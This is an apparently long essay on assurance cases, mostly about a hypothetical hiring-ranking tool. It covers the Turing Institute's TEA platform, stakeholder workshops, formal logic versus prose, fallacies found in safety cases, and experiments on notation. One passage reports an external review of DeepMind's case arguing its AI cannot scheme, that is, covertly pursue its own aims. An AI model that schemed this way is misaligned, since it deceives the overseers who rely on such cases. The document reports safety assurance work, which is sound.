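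The Alan Turing Institute's *Presenting Trustworthy Assurance* describes an invented betting company whose software predicts which customers are problem gamblers. The company wants to be able to explain these predictions to customers, so it holds workshops with them during planning. The customers prefer plain explanations to technical ones, but trust an explanation more if an independent auditor has checked it. The company therefore considers both customers and auditors when it chooses its algorithm and decides what to document. This means the customers influence the design of the software as well as the wording of the assurance case.

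The Institute also discusses a chatbot that offers therapy to soldiers returning from deployment. Its developers cite soldiers' ratings of its avatar to support a claim that the chatbot is an accessible form of therapy. A reviewer could reply that the ratings show soldiers find the avatar friendly, not that they can get therapy from it. The Institute holds that a claim's validity depends partly on whether the people evaluating the case accept it as a reasonable justification.

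### Reusable argument patterns

The platform offers argument patterns, which are templates for common goals, so that teams don't have to write an argument from scratch. After workshops in 2022, the project team and participants developed one for fairness and one for explainability, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies*. The explainability pattern covers transparency and accountability, responsible project governance, informed and autonomous decisions, and sustainable impact. The table applies the fairness pattern's four properties to the ranking tool, using invented claims and questions.

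| Property | What the provider might claim | What applicants might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Bias mitigation | The provider removed hiring decisions that favoured men from the training data | Does the tool still penalise part-time work? |
| Non-exclusion | People can apply through the tool with a screen reader | What about people who have no computer at home? |
| Non-discrimination | The selection-rate ratio is at least 0.80 | Why 0.80, and what is the ratio for mothers? |
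| Equitable impact | Shortlisted women get interviews as often as shortlisted men | Can a rejected applicant find out why and appeal? |

A provider working alone might have filled in only the third row. The pattern makes the other rows harder to overlook, but the provider still has to ask the applicants what their questions are.

### Who took part, and what they said

The platform's developers have run projects on three kinds of technology. In the earliest, on digital mental health, they interviewed administrators from 10 UK universities and held workshops with 25 students. They then brought together 30 policy-makers, developers and researchers, and held separate workshops for 20 people who had used mental health technology or cared for someone who did. The McPin Foundation, a mental health research charity, recruited these 20 participants and led their sessions, according to the Alan Turing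 Institute's *Appendix* on methods.

Only the policy-makers, developers and researchers tried to build assurance cases. They worked in two groups on an imaginary system that advises psychiatrists during consultations. One group wrote about fair outcomes for patients and the other about protecting psychiatrists' professional judgement. Neither group finished, which the Alan Turing Institute's *Co-Designing Trustworthy Assurance* attributes to the limited time, participants' unfamiliarity with the method and the difficulty of agreeing on a goal. More time and training would help with the first two problems, but the Institute expects some differences between professions to remain.

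In a survey afterwards, 13 of 15 respondents agreed that the method would help identify ethical risks, and 12 agreed that it would help communicate that a technology is trustworthy. Nobody disagreed with either statement, and policy-makers gave four of the five undecided answers.

The users of mental health technology said whether sample claims by a fictional developer reassured them and what evidence they would expect for each. The organisers did not ask these users to write cases themselves, because both the organisers and the charity doubted that the method would be accessible enough in the time available. Many of the users distrusted the technology and the companies behind it. One said of long privacy policies, "it is not consent because you are not informed". Another asked how a system that analyses speech would handle dialect and slang.

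Some users also wanted developers to look beyond the characteristics that equality law protects, to factors such as class and access to technology. The project team added this to the fairness pattern, which asks developers to consider disadvantages such as poverty and poor housing. This is the project's clearest sign that participants had influence. They changed a template that later developers may use, but no developer changed a product as a result of the workshops.

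Burr and colleagues held workshops for the 2023 digital health project with regulators and policy-makers, with practitioners such as software engineers and managers, and with researchers. They did not hold one for patients. The regulators welcomed the idea that developers would have to explain how they had made a system fair, but some asked how a developer could vouch for how others would use it. The ranking tool's provider has this problem too, since an employer can ignore a fair shortlist.

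Practitioners said that companies usually start thinking about ethics only when someone identifies a specific risk or fears for the company's reputation. Several researchers found it hard to write claims about fairness itself rather than good project management. They also noted that evidence may satisfy one group but not another. These findings support consulting several groups, but also suggest that even specialists need help to write a useful fairness claim.

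The third project, in 2024, was about digital twins, which are computer models of a real system, such as a heart or a power network, that change with it. Burr, Anderson and colleagues report in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins* that workshop participants prioritised explainability in healthcare, accuracy in environmental modelling and safety in infrastructure. Participants in a September 2024 event included industry leaders, academics, policy-makers and technologists, according to the Digital Twin Hub's *Navigating trust and ethics in the digital twin landscape*.

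The project also surveyed 50 practitioners, 33 of them in the UK. The Alan Turing Institute's *Analysis of Survey Results* says that 48% thought a tool for writing structured arguments would increase trust in their digital twins. Another 38% were interested but needed more information, and 14% saw no value in one. Asked what would help them adopt the platform, most wanted proof that building a case was worth the effort. The institute's *Survey Methodology and Information* explains that the survey reached people through professional newsletters and social media, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most practitioners.

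All three projects collected opinions and worked through examples. None tested whether patients or users understood a finished case or could tell a good case from a bad one, or whether systems with a TEA case treated people better than those without one. Burr and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of evidence. They cite a study that found few examples of successful safety cases in healthcare, and say the shortage is worse for ethical goals because the method is so new.

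### The platform's state and its open challenges

By January 2026 the platform had a case builder, a training curriculum and a section where people could browse published cases and patterns, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*. Teams could comment on individual elements of a case and control who could view or edit it. The developers planned to let others write plugins. Since October 2024, a research programme on digital twins of the heart and blood vessels has provided some of the project's support.

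The platform's developers list several unsolved problems. Consulting many people can take a lot of time and organisational capacity, which can be difficult for large or scattered teams, and many organisations lack the necessary skills. In their 2024 report, Burr and colleagues also wanted better access controls for sensitive information, modules that teams could reuse in other cases, and a short summary of each case. The platform's file format differed from SACM's proposed format, which made it harder to exchange cases with other tools.

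### How much structure to impose

The platform still uses diagrams. Its case builder draws boxes and arrows, and the boxes come in fixed types. When a writer selects a property claim, they can add another claim or some evidence beneath it. The diagrams therefore have a fixed syntax, though a simpler one than GSN's, which makes them formal in the first of the three meanings.

The Turing Institute deliberately kept its method simple. Its 2022 version drew on GSN but left out elements such as strategies, because the institute expected GSN's formal rules to be a barrier for people new to the method. Burr and colleagues likewise chose to make arguments accessible to non-technical readers, even though their cases could then express less than GSN or SACM. But the University of York's *Trustworthy Assurance for Autonomous Systems* reports that the university has studied whether GSN could give the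 method a firmer foundation.

Supporters of GSN and TEA therefore agree that an argument should have a schema, but disagree about how many rules the schema should have. A new user can learn three types of box in a few minutes, but the writer then has to explain more in words. In the ranking tool's case, a GSN writer can mark "employers interview the applicants whom the tool shortlists" as an assumption. A writer who has only claims and evidence must add a note that nobody has checked it, and may forget to.

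### Vague wording and cases that are hard to compare

Plain words can be as vague as technical ones. Heavner and Holloway's control system example includes the premise that all identified hazards "have been eliminated". Their argument shows only that one hazard has been eliminated and the other two are unlikely enough to tolerate. Someone who read only the list of premises would think the system safer than the argument shows.

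A glossary helps when a word is undefined, and wording rules can apply to prose as well as diagrams. Neither helps if people have not agreed what a word should mean. One practitioner in the digital twins survey complained, "It is hard to objectively measure public good." A team has to agree on a meaning before it can write a precise claim, which is a reason to involve other people early.

A developer in the mental health workshops raised a more practical objection. The method is so open-ended that it is hard to know what to include or to compare cases from different manufacturers. The Turing Institute replies that argument patterns and guidance will make cases more alike. They will, but only up to a point. Two providers could both use the fairness pattern to claim non-discrimination, one because its tool shortlists women and men at similar rates and the other because its tool gives qualified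 women and men similar chances. An employer would find the claims in the same place in each case but could not compare the numbers.

One policy-maker suggested replacing fairness with less abstract goals, such as conformity with data protection law. This would make a provider's case easier for auditors to check and to compare with others, but the case would no longer address fairness, which is what applicants care about. It would be better for a group of providers, employers and applicants to agree on a few measures that every case must report, and to let each provider argue for others as well. IEEE has opened a programme to develop assurance standards for digital mental healthcare with the people concerned, and a similar programme for hiring could choose these measures.

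### Participation without influence

A company can also consult people and then do what it had already planned. A policy-maker in the mental health workshops had seen many equality assessments that were "little more than a tickbox exercise". A researcher added that assurance might not be in the interest of profit. Critics of ethical assurance cases call the worst outcome "ethics-washing", in which a company selects evidence that makes its product look more ethical than it is. A company could use a list of workshops with applicants in this way.

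The Turing Institute replies that a team has to build its case throughout the project, so it cannot just fill in a form at the end. It also suggests that public bodies could require a case from companies that bid for contracts, which would give companies a financial reason to write one. Burr and colleagues rely more on openness, because outsiders can find the gaps in a published argument and hold the company to account.

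Publication is a good safeguard, but the platform lets each team decide who sees its case, and Burr and colleagues accept that privacy, intellectual property and security can be reasons to limit access. A provider with a weak argument has the most to gain from citing these reasons. A public employer that buys the ranking tool could prevent this by requiring publication in the contract, with exceptions only for specific details.

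Outsiders also need a way to see whether consultation changed anything. The provider could record each objection from applicants, how it responded and any resulting change to the tool, much as Assurance 2.0 requires an answer to every defeater. If 30 applicants objected to the minimum of 0.80 and the provider kept it, the provider would have to record its reason, which readers could then judge.

Such a record makes it embarrassing to ignore people, but the provider still makes the decision. Applicants would have real power only if someone decided beforehand what happens when they and the provider disagree. For example, an employer could promise not to buy a tool if a panel of applicants had rejected its minimum. The panel would need members who resemble the people the tool ranks, including those with little time or confidence to attend meetings. It might also make a choice the provider considers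 unreasonable. None of the three TEA projects tried such an arrangement.

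## Which errors a formal argument can catch

Formal checking is worth doing only if it finds mistakes that people make in real assurance cases and that reviewers would otherwise miss. In 2015, Graydon looked in the papers that proposed formal checking for evidence that it does.

Graydon searched four digital libraries for "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument". One library returned 40,283 results for the second phrase, so he looked at only the first 60 results wherever a list was long. He picked 72 papers from their titles and abstracts, read them in full and kept 20. He worked alone, and another researcher might have kept a slightly different set, but Graydon wanted to find out what kinds of proposal existed rather than count them.

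Eleven papers propose putting all or part of an argument's content into symbolic logic. Four propose formalising only the syntax of diagrams, for example so that software could report an error when someone enters "Railway hazards" as a system's name. Others propose generating an argument from an existing proof, or labelling a diagram so that engineers could search it for every catastrophic hazard.

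Six of the 20 papers claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in an argument, but none of the 20 gave substantial evidence of any benefit. Two papers gave formal rules for GSN that forbade one goal from supporting another, which GSN explicitly allows. According to Graydon, only Rushby acknowledged that the benefit was a hypothesis that needed testing.

Only one paper, by Sokolsky, Lee and Heimdahl, tried to show that machine checking would solve a real problem. It cited a finding that logical fallacies are common in safety arguments. That finding supports machine checking only if a machine can detect those kinds of fallacies.

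### Errors of form and errors of meaning

A formal fallacy is an error visible in an argument's form alone, so it remains when meaningless symbols replace the words. Suppose the provider of the ranking tool argues that a fair tool would pass the selection test, that its tool passed, and that its tool is therefore fair. The conclusion does not follow, because an unfair tool might pass too. This argument has the form "if A then B; B; therefore A", which is called affirming the consequent and is invalid whatever A and B mean. A prover would always reject it. The textbook that Graydon uses lists eight formal fallacies, including using the conclusion as a premise and relying on premises that contradict each other.

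An informal fallacy is visible only to someone who knows what the words mean. Graydon's example is the fictional Desert Bank. He wrote an argument about it in Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from facts and rules. In English, the program contains three statements:

- Desert Bank is a bank.
- A bank is adjacent to a river.
- If X is a kind of Z, and Z is adjacent to Y, then X is adjacent to Y.

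Prolog concludes that Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. A person can see that "bank" means a business in one line and the side of a river in another, but Prolog processes only the symbol, which is the same in both.

The ranking tool's case could contain a less obvious version of this error. In the test, "applicant" might mean someone who submitted a complete application, while in the employers' records it might mean anyone who started one. A prover would accept a comparison of the two groups, even though women may be more likely to abandon a long form.

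Sometimes it takes judgement to decide whether an argument is fallacious. It is usually a mistake to conclude that something is absent because nobody has shown that it is present, but Graydon points out that a householder who looks inside her garage and sees no car has good reason to believe there is no car. The difference is the quality of the search. The provider's argument would be weak if it claimed that the tool is fair because no woman has complained, since rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. An argument of the same form would be much stronger if the provider had reviewed hundreds of rejected applications and found no qualified women among them.

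### Forty-five fallacies in three safety cases

The finding Sokolsky and colleagues cited comes from *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues. Greenwell and colleagues chose three of eight publicly available safety cases because people without specialist knowledge could follow them. The first concerned a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically. The second was a preliminary study of a single safety case for all European airspace. The third argued that the Opalinus Clay, a Swiss rock formation, could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years.

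Two reviewers read each case separately, then agreed on which of their comments identified real fallacies. They ended with 45 fallacies of seven types. The table gives an invented example of each type from the ranking tool's case.

| Type of fallacy | Count | Example | Why a prover might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The provider has a policy against bias, so the tool is unbiased | The writer can add this inference as a rule |
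| Fallacious use of language | 10 | "Accurate" describes dates in one claim and rankings in another | Both claims use the same symbol |
| Red herring | 5 | Thousands of employers use the tool, so it is fair | The writer can add a rule that makes popularity count |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | The case leaves out the results for part-time workers | No rule asks for those results |
| Hasty inductive generalisation | 4 | The tool is fair at three employers, so it is fair at all of them | The writer can enter the three as a complete list |
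| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The ratio was 0.86, so the shortlisted women are the best qualified | The writer can add this inference as a rule |
| Fallacy of composition | 2 | The tool is fair and recruiters are fair, so hiring is fair | The prover has no facts about how recruiters react to rankings |

Graydon holds that none of these types is strictly formal. He accepts that a prover stops people from drawing conclusions that their symbolic premises don't support. But a writer can assert a rule such as `code_reviewed ∧ unit_tests_passed ⇒ meets_deadlines`, and the proof will succeed even though reviewing a program and testing its parts does not show that it will finish its work on time. Formalising an argument may move an error into a false premise, or into the part that stays in ordinary language, where a person still has to find it.

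The airspace study shows why inferring the safety of a whole system from the safety of its parts requires real-world knowledge. It argued that the whole airspace is safe because each region is safe, but did not consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region. A prover can account for handovers only if someone includes them in its input.

The total of 45 makes the errors look more varied than they were. All but one of the 16 cases of "wrong reasons" repeated a single inference in the argument about vertical distance, so counting that inference once would leave 31. In one example of "wrong reasons", four premises were offered to support the claim that there was enough evidence that the design of flight-crew training was valid. Only one was relevant, because the others stated that the team had specified parts of the training, which does not show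 that the training was good.

The waste case had only two of the 45 fallacies, and both reviewers found it the most convincing. It was written in bulleted prose, while the reviewers read only the GSN parts of the other two cases. This is weak evidence in favor of prose, because the cases also differed in subject, authors and stage of completion.

Three cases also cannot show that formal fallacies are rare everywhere. Greenwell and colleagues later drew up a list of 33 fallacies for safety engineers, and left out formal ones because they thought them unlikely to appear in safety arguments. However, their reviewers had noted any faulty reasoning they found, which would have included formal fallacies. Graydon adds that nobody knows how often reviewers overlook formal fallacies.

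### The reply from supporters of formal logic

Rushby instead argues from the same study that human review does not seem particularly reliable, because the two reviewers disagreed so much. The published totals support him, since they imply that only eight of the 45 fallacies were flagged by both reviewers. That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because one reviewer stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times. But in the case about vertical distance, each reviewer found two examples of misleading language, and they had none in common.

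His remedy is for machines to check the logic so that people can concentrate on the evidence. This might help even with an informal fallacy such as the repeated inference. In a symbolic version, the writer could state that inference once, as a general rule that a training programme is valid if someone has specified its contents. A reviewer would then have to judge one line instead of noticing the same flaw 15 times, and rejecting that line would break every proof that used it. The prover would not find the flaw, but a tired reviewer would be more likely to notice it than in the original.

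Graydon doubts that the work divides so neatly. Suppose engineers time a task without interruptions, although the real system will interrupt it. The measurement looks unsound by itself, but it may be harmless if a later step allows for the interruptions. To find out, a reviewer has to follow the premise into the formal part of the argument. Reviewers who see only the list of premises might reject a good case or approve a bad one.

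Rushby's advice to break large items of evidence into smaller ones, connected by explicit reasoning, is a partial answer. The allowance for interruptions would then be a separate premise that reviewers could see. But the argument would be longer, and somebody would still have to decide when to stop dividing the evidence.

More recent work offers examples but no comparison of formal and informal versions of the same case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a case that Google DeepMind had published. DeepMind had argued that its AI was not capable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims of its own. The reviewers found substantive new concerns that affected the scope of the case. This is better evidence than an invented example, because DeepMind had already thought the case fit to publish.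 But one of the reviewers, Bloomfield, helped create the method, and a careful team might have found the same problems without Assurance 2.0.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), by contrast, starts from the premise that safety cases can improve substantially without additional notations or tools. It warns against writing a case only after the engineering is finished, because this invites confirmation bias and leaves the case unread. A prover does little to prevent these problems, since a team can write a valid proof about decisions it has already made.

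Graydon proposed an experiment to test Rushby's claim. One group of volunteers would review an argument for informal fallacies only, as if a machine had already checked its form. A second group would look for both formal and informal fallacies. The experimenters would compare how long each group took and count the formal fallacies that the second group missed.

### The uncertainty behind the ratio of 0.86

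The ranking tool's case contains an error that a prover could catch, but only if someone first wrote the right rule. The measured ratio of 0.86 is above the minimum of 0.80, but its 95% confidence interval extends well below that minimum. Statisticians calculate the interval from the natural logarithm of the ratio, because the uncertainty is then roughly symmetrical:

1. The ratio is 0.215 ÷ 0.250 = 0.86, and its logarithm is −0.151.
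2. The standard error, which measures how much the logarithm would typically vary between samples, is √(1/215 − 1/1,000 + 1/250 − 1/1,000) = 0.0816.
3. The interval for the logarithm is −0.151 ± 1.96 × 0.0816, or −0.311 to 0.009.
4. Converting back gives e^−0.311 = 0.73 and e^0.009 = 1.01.

If the provider repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the tool's true ratio. An interval from 0.73 to 1.01 does not exclude a true ratio below 0.80 or a ratio of 1, which would mean equal selection rates. With the same selection rates, the provider would have had to test about 4,900 women and 4,900 men to raise the lower end to 0.80.

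Now suppose the provider writes an axiom that the test record, once accepted, establishes that the tool's true ratio is at least 0.80. The prover will use this axiom without reporting an error. A reviewer who checks the record against the axiom may also miss the problem, because the record gives 0.86. The axiom mistakenly treats a measurement from one sample as the true value, and the form of the argument doesn't reveal this. Greenwell and colleagues list "insufficient sample size" under mathematical fallacies.

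Under a better rule, a test would support the claim only if the lower end of its 95% interval was at least 0.80. The provider would then have to enter 0.73, and the proof would fail. It would fail again after every update to the tool until the evidence was good enough, even if the people who understood the statistics had left the company. This is an advantage of machine checking, but someone who knows statistics has to write the rule.

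GSN's syntax would not expose the error either, because the goal about the test result is true and the test record supports it. A template could expose it by including a blank for the interval. The record structure in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 already has a place for the uncertainty of each item of evidence. If a provider filled this in honestly, reviewers would have the figure they need, but someone would still have to compare it with the minimum.

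In plain language, the provider could write: "In our test the tool shortlisted 86 women for every 100 men. Allowing for chance, the true figure could plausibly be from 73 to 101." An applicant who reads this can see that the tool may fall short of the provider's own minimum. Without the second sentence, few applicants could work out the range themselves. Consulting them might still help, because someone could ask how sure the provider is, but it would be unwise to rely on someone asking.

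All three formats can therefore include the interval, and requiring it matters more than which format is used. The interval accounts only for chance, though, so a test of 100,000 unrealistic applications would produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. Requiring the lower end to reach 0.80 would also fail some fair tools whose providers could not afford a large test. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether failing those tools is better than approving some unfair ones.

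### Whether the notation shapes the argument

A notation might also affect which errors people make. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation used for a safety case influences the structure of its argument. Hobbs works for BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars, trains and medical equipment. A later company paper, *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), cites the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. The suggested reason is that an analyst who uses GSN sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. This is close to Leveson's objection to safety cases in general, and it would apply equally to a proof or an essay with the same starting point.

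Between 2010 and 2016, the company wrote six assurance cases for its operating system. It prepared each case in two versions, one in GSN for outside auditors and one as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked probabilities, for its own safety engineers. All six cases satisfied the auditors.

For the 2018 certification, the engineers kept GSN but added the method of eliminative argumentation, in which engineers record every reason to think the system unsafe and then try to rule each one out. They found more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed. Some were trivial, but others took time to fix, and the company had to submit 13 requests to its certification body, each with a plan for correcting a problem.

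One problem concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submit a change for review. For the earlier cases, the company had asked programmers whether they followed this rule, and they said yes. An audit of randomly chosen reviews supported their answer. When the company instead asked whether anyone could remember a time when someone had not followed the rule, some programmers said that people did not always publish new results after revising a change. They had worried about this for some time but had never had a good opportunity to mention it.

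The company had no control group, so the new question may not fully explain why its engineers found new problems. Engineers who examine a product for the seventh time may find new problems anyway, and Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found the examples in the paper. Still, six earlier attempts using diagrams or probability calculations had missed them. The provider of the ranking tool could copy the approach with little effort by asking its staff and customers, "Can you think of a woman the tool ranked too low?"

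In an interview on episode 421 of the podcast *Embedded*, Hobbs put the number of additional problems at about 25 and said that the company took its findings to the people responsible for GSN, who later added a way to express doubt to the standard. Version 3's symbols for objections let a writer record the answer to such a question, but they don't ensure that anyone asks it.

### Automated review

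People have long wanted software to find informal fallacies too, because expert reviewers are expensive. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues proposed this in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2016), before modern language models existed. Graydon wrote in 2015 that computers process the form of an argument but not its meaning. That is still true of provers, but a language model can often tell from the surrounding words that "bank" has two meanings, so it can at least attempt the review that Graydon reserved for people.

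*LLMs as Judges* tests how well language models review assurance cases. The researchers turned established review criteria into precise rules and used them to write instructions for four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model reviewed GSN cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and sorted the models' strengths and weaknesses by topic.

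DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. Most of the models wrote relatively good reviews, but they sometimes reported problems that did not exist or gave advice too general to help the case's developers. The researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. The three scores measure the quality of a review as advice, not the share of a case's errors that the model finds. A clear, detailed review of the ranking tool's case could still miss that the interval extends below 0.80.

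Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, studied the connections in a case instead. They represented 46 cases written by people and 217 generated by GPT-4o as graphs, with claims and evidence as points and the support between them as links. They trained graph neural networks, which learn from both the text at each point and the pattern of links, on two tasks.

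One task was to predict whether two elements of a case should be linked. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every real link ranked above every false one. On cases written by people, the best network, UniGraph, scored 0.855. Three small Llama and Qwen language models, given only the text, scored between 0.51 and 0.59. When the researchers trained UniGraph only on cases written by GPT-4o, its score on human cases fell to 0.667. Training on both kinds raised it to 0.868.

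A tool like this could show that a claim about future applicants normally needs more support than a test record. But it learns which links are common, whether or not they are justified. If many writers cite a policy against bias as proof that a system is unbiased, the network will learn to treat that link as normal. Ikhwantri and Marijan acknowledge that the patterns do not ensure logical soundness.

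The other job was to tell whether a person or GPT-4o had written a case, so that engineers could look more closely at generated ones. The best networks were right for 70 of the 72 test cases (97.2%), but 61 of the 72 came from GPT-4o, so a program that always answered "GPT-4o" would have been right 84.7% of the time. Of the 46 human cases, 39 came from a single collection about drones, in a different format from the rest. None of GPT-4o's cases came from that collection, so the networks may have learned to recognise the drone cases rather than human writing.

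Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, which are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. A more useful test would start with a sound case and plant known errors in it. For the ranking tool, the experimenters could give "applicant" two meanings, delete the goal that test applicants resemble real ones, and leave out the interval. They would then count the planted errors each model found and the false errors it reported, and compare the results with those of a prover and a group of human reviewers on the same case.

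## Who can understand the result

GSN's supporters expect diagrams to help all readers of an assurance case, while Holloway expects some readers to do better with text. Graydon warns that symbolic logic may exclude anyone who has not studied it, which can include managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors.

Graydon adds that this could make a system less safe overall. Suppose a prover finds two mistakes in the ranking tool's case, but an employer who cannot read the symbols misses the condition that the tool is only for office jobs and uses it to hire drivers. Applicants could be worse off even though the provider's argument would be sounder.

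In the papers Graydon surveyed, one team reported that some industrial partners saw no use in the formal part of a security argument and wanted to go straight to the informal part. Another team, which had expressed a drone's safety argument in logic, noted that the argument has to convince a certification authority, not a specialist in logic.

These are anecdotes, and direct evidence has been scarce. de la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models*, noted a "general lack of experiments related to safety certification". Participants in the experiments described below worked with security risk assessments, requirements, passages from safety standards or software tests. These resemble parts of an assurance case, but none of the experiments used an actual one. How far the results apply to assurance cases depends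 largely on what the participants had to do.

### Finding a fact

*Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, by Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, compared tables with diagrams. The diagrams used CORAS, a notation in which arrows connect icons for threats, weaknesses, incidents and assets. The tables gave the same information in columns, with a row for each way an attack could unfold. Students had 40 minutes to answer 12 questions, such as which assets a particular incident could harm, and could consult the table or diagram throughout. In the first study, 69 students each used one format to read about a healthcare network. In the second, 83 students used both formats, one for the healthcare network and the other for an online bank.

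*Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* (Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi, 2017) reports a similar experiment, run online with 61 professionals who had an average of nearly ten years' work experience. It added a third format, a diagram that gave each element's type in words instead of an icon.

The table below gives the average recall, the share of the correct items that participants listed. If four claims in the ranking tool's case depended on the selection test and a reader listed three of them, the reader's recall would be 0.75.

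| Participants | Table | Diagram with word labels | Diagram with icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 students | 0.89 | Not tested | 0.73 |
| 83 students | 0.88 | Not tested | 0.68 |
| 61 professionals | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

People who used tables also listed fewer wrong items. Word labels seem to make diagrams easier to use, although the difference in recall between the two kinds of diagram was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

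About 70% of the professionals used a search function in both the table group, which had the best scores, and the icon group, which had the worst. The ease of searching tables on a computer therefore does not explain the professionals' results.

A mistake in the professionals' experiment may have favoured tables. Five of the 12 questions given to the diagram groups used terms from the table. Labunets and colleagues discarded those questions for everyone, but the diagram groups had already spent time on them and rated the questions as less clear. The student studies did not have this problem, and their results were in the same direction.

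de la Vara and colleagues tested ordinary prose against diagrams. Sixteen computer science students each read one two-page passage from a safety standard and a diagram of another passage. The passages came from DO-178C and from EN 50128, a standard for railway software. The diagrams were in UML, with boxes for items such as activities and documents and lines for the relationships between them. The students had to identify 11 requirements in each passage.

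The students scored 17% higher on average with the diagrams, on a measure that combines recall with the share of answers that were correct. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). If the format had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. With only 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage, so it does not show that the formats are equally good. The students seemed to find it easier to work out when a requirement applies from the text than from the diagrams.

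A table is text with a visible structure, so a reader who wants the provider's minimum ratio can go straight to the right column. The success of tables is therefore not evidence in favor of prose. A provider could put its main figures in a table whichever notation it chose for the argument.

### Following a chain of reasoning

To evaluate the ranking tool's case, a reader has to understand how its claims depend on each other, as well as find the figure of 0.80. The reader must see that if the employers' records are wrong, the claim about similar applicants loses its support, and so does the claim about women, which depends on it.

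Some questions in the risk experiments required several steps. In one, participants had to identify the least serious consequence of any incident that a hacker could cause and that regular security advice to customers could prevent. On a scale from 0 to 1, students scored 0.82 on these questions with tables and 0.73 with diagrams in the first study, and 0.89 and 0.73 in the second. Professionals scored 0.91 with tables, 0.78 with labelled diagrams and 0.63 with icons.

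Tables kept their lead on harder questions but could lose it on even harder ones. In the first student study, scores with tables fell from 0.94 on simple questions to 0.82 on complex ones, while scores with diagrams fell from 0.80 to 0.73. Labunets and colleagues suggest increasing the difficulty until the relationships no longer fit easily into table rows.

An assurance argument may be harder to follow in a table than a risk assessment is. Each row of a risk table describes a complete route from an attacker to a loss, so the reader can follow it from left to right. In Heavner and Holloway's tabular format for arguments, each row contains only one step. A reader who starts at the conclusion, R5, has to find R1 and R4, and then go from R4 to R2 and R3. In a diagram, the reader could follow arrows between the steps.

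Diagrams may work best as an addition to text. In *On the Effect of Using SysML Requirement Diagrams to Comprehend Requirements*, Scanniello, Staron and colleagues (2014) gave 87 students in Italy and Sweden written requirements for a car and a security system. For one of the two systems, each student also received diagrams showing how the requirements depended on one another. The students answered nine multiple-choice questions per system, such as which features were strongly connected to a car's maximum acceleration. An answer counted only if they ticked every correct option and no wrong one.

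The Italian students answered 66% of the questions correctly with the extra diagrams and 45% without them. The Swedish students answered 51% correctly with the diagrams and 39% without. Both differences were statistically significant, and the diagrams did not slow the students down. However, the diagrams made explicit some connections that students without them had to infer from the text. A written list of those connections might have helped just as much.

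People can also learn to read a tree of goals, which is roughly the shape of a GSN argument. In *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees*, Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2025) tested a notation in which an attacker's goal branches into smaller goals and the defender's responses. They trained 25 novices online and 49 in person, then asked them to judge statements about the notation's rules, answer questions about example trees, and extend some of the trees.

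Both groups scored significantly above the thresholds the researchers had set for adequate understanding. Nobody read the same information as text, so the experiment cannot show whether trees are easier to understand than text. GSN readers also have a harder task in one respect, because a GSN diagram does not show how much each supporting claim contributes, whereas an attack-defence tree shows whether an attacker must achieve all the smaller goals or only one of them.

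### Spotting a flaw

The experiment closest to reviewing an argument is about software tests. Hoisl, Sobernig and Strembeck's *Comparing Three Notations for Defining Scenario-based Model Tests* reports how 20 software professionals worked with tests in three notations: sentences built around fixed keywords, diagrams of messages, and program code. In the sentence format, a test for the ranking tool might read, "Given two equally qualified applicants, when one of them has a career break, then the tool gives both the same score."

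Each participant completed six tasks. In three of them, the test passed, and the participant had to predict whether certain changes to the software model would make the test fail. In the other three, the test failed, and the participant had to mark the lines responsible and then judge whether certain changes would fix the problem.

Participants answered 86.5% of all questions correctly with sentences, 77% with diagrams and 78.5% with code. They were also fastest with sentences, taking about 54 minutes for six tasks, compared with 82 with diagrams and 73 with code. On the failing tests alone, they answered 80% correctly with sentences, 71% with diagrams and 69% with code, calculated from the published counts.

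This is modest evidence in favour of structured sentences. Hoisl and colleagues reported averages without testing whether the differences could be due to chance, and five participants complained about the small print in the diagrams. The researchers also had not yet analysed the lines that participants marked as faulty, so the scores measure how well people judged proposed repairs, but not how often they located the fault.

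The faults also differed from the usual errors in safety cases. Each failing test conflicted with the model it was testing, and software can detect such a conflict. The researchers had replaced meaningful names with labels such as "ClassA" so that knowing the subject would not help anyone. In the ranking tool's case, however, a reader needs to know something about how people apply for jobs to notice that "applicant" has two meanings.

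The best format may also depend on the kind of problem. Labunets and colleagues summarise experiments by Stålhane and Sindre in which people looked for threats to a system. Written descriptions helped them find threats from the system's functions or its users' behaviour, while diagrams helped them find threats from its internal workings. For the ranking tool, text might help a reviewer realise that employers could ignore the shortlist, and a diagram might make it easier to notice that an error in the CV-reading software would affect every ranking.

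### Symbols and fixed phrases

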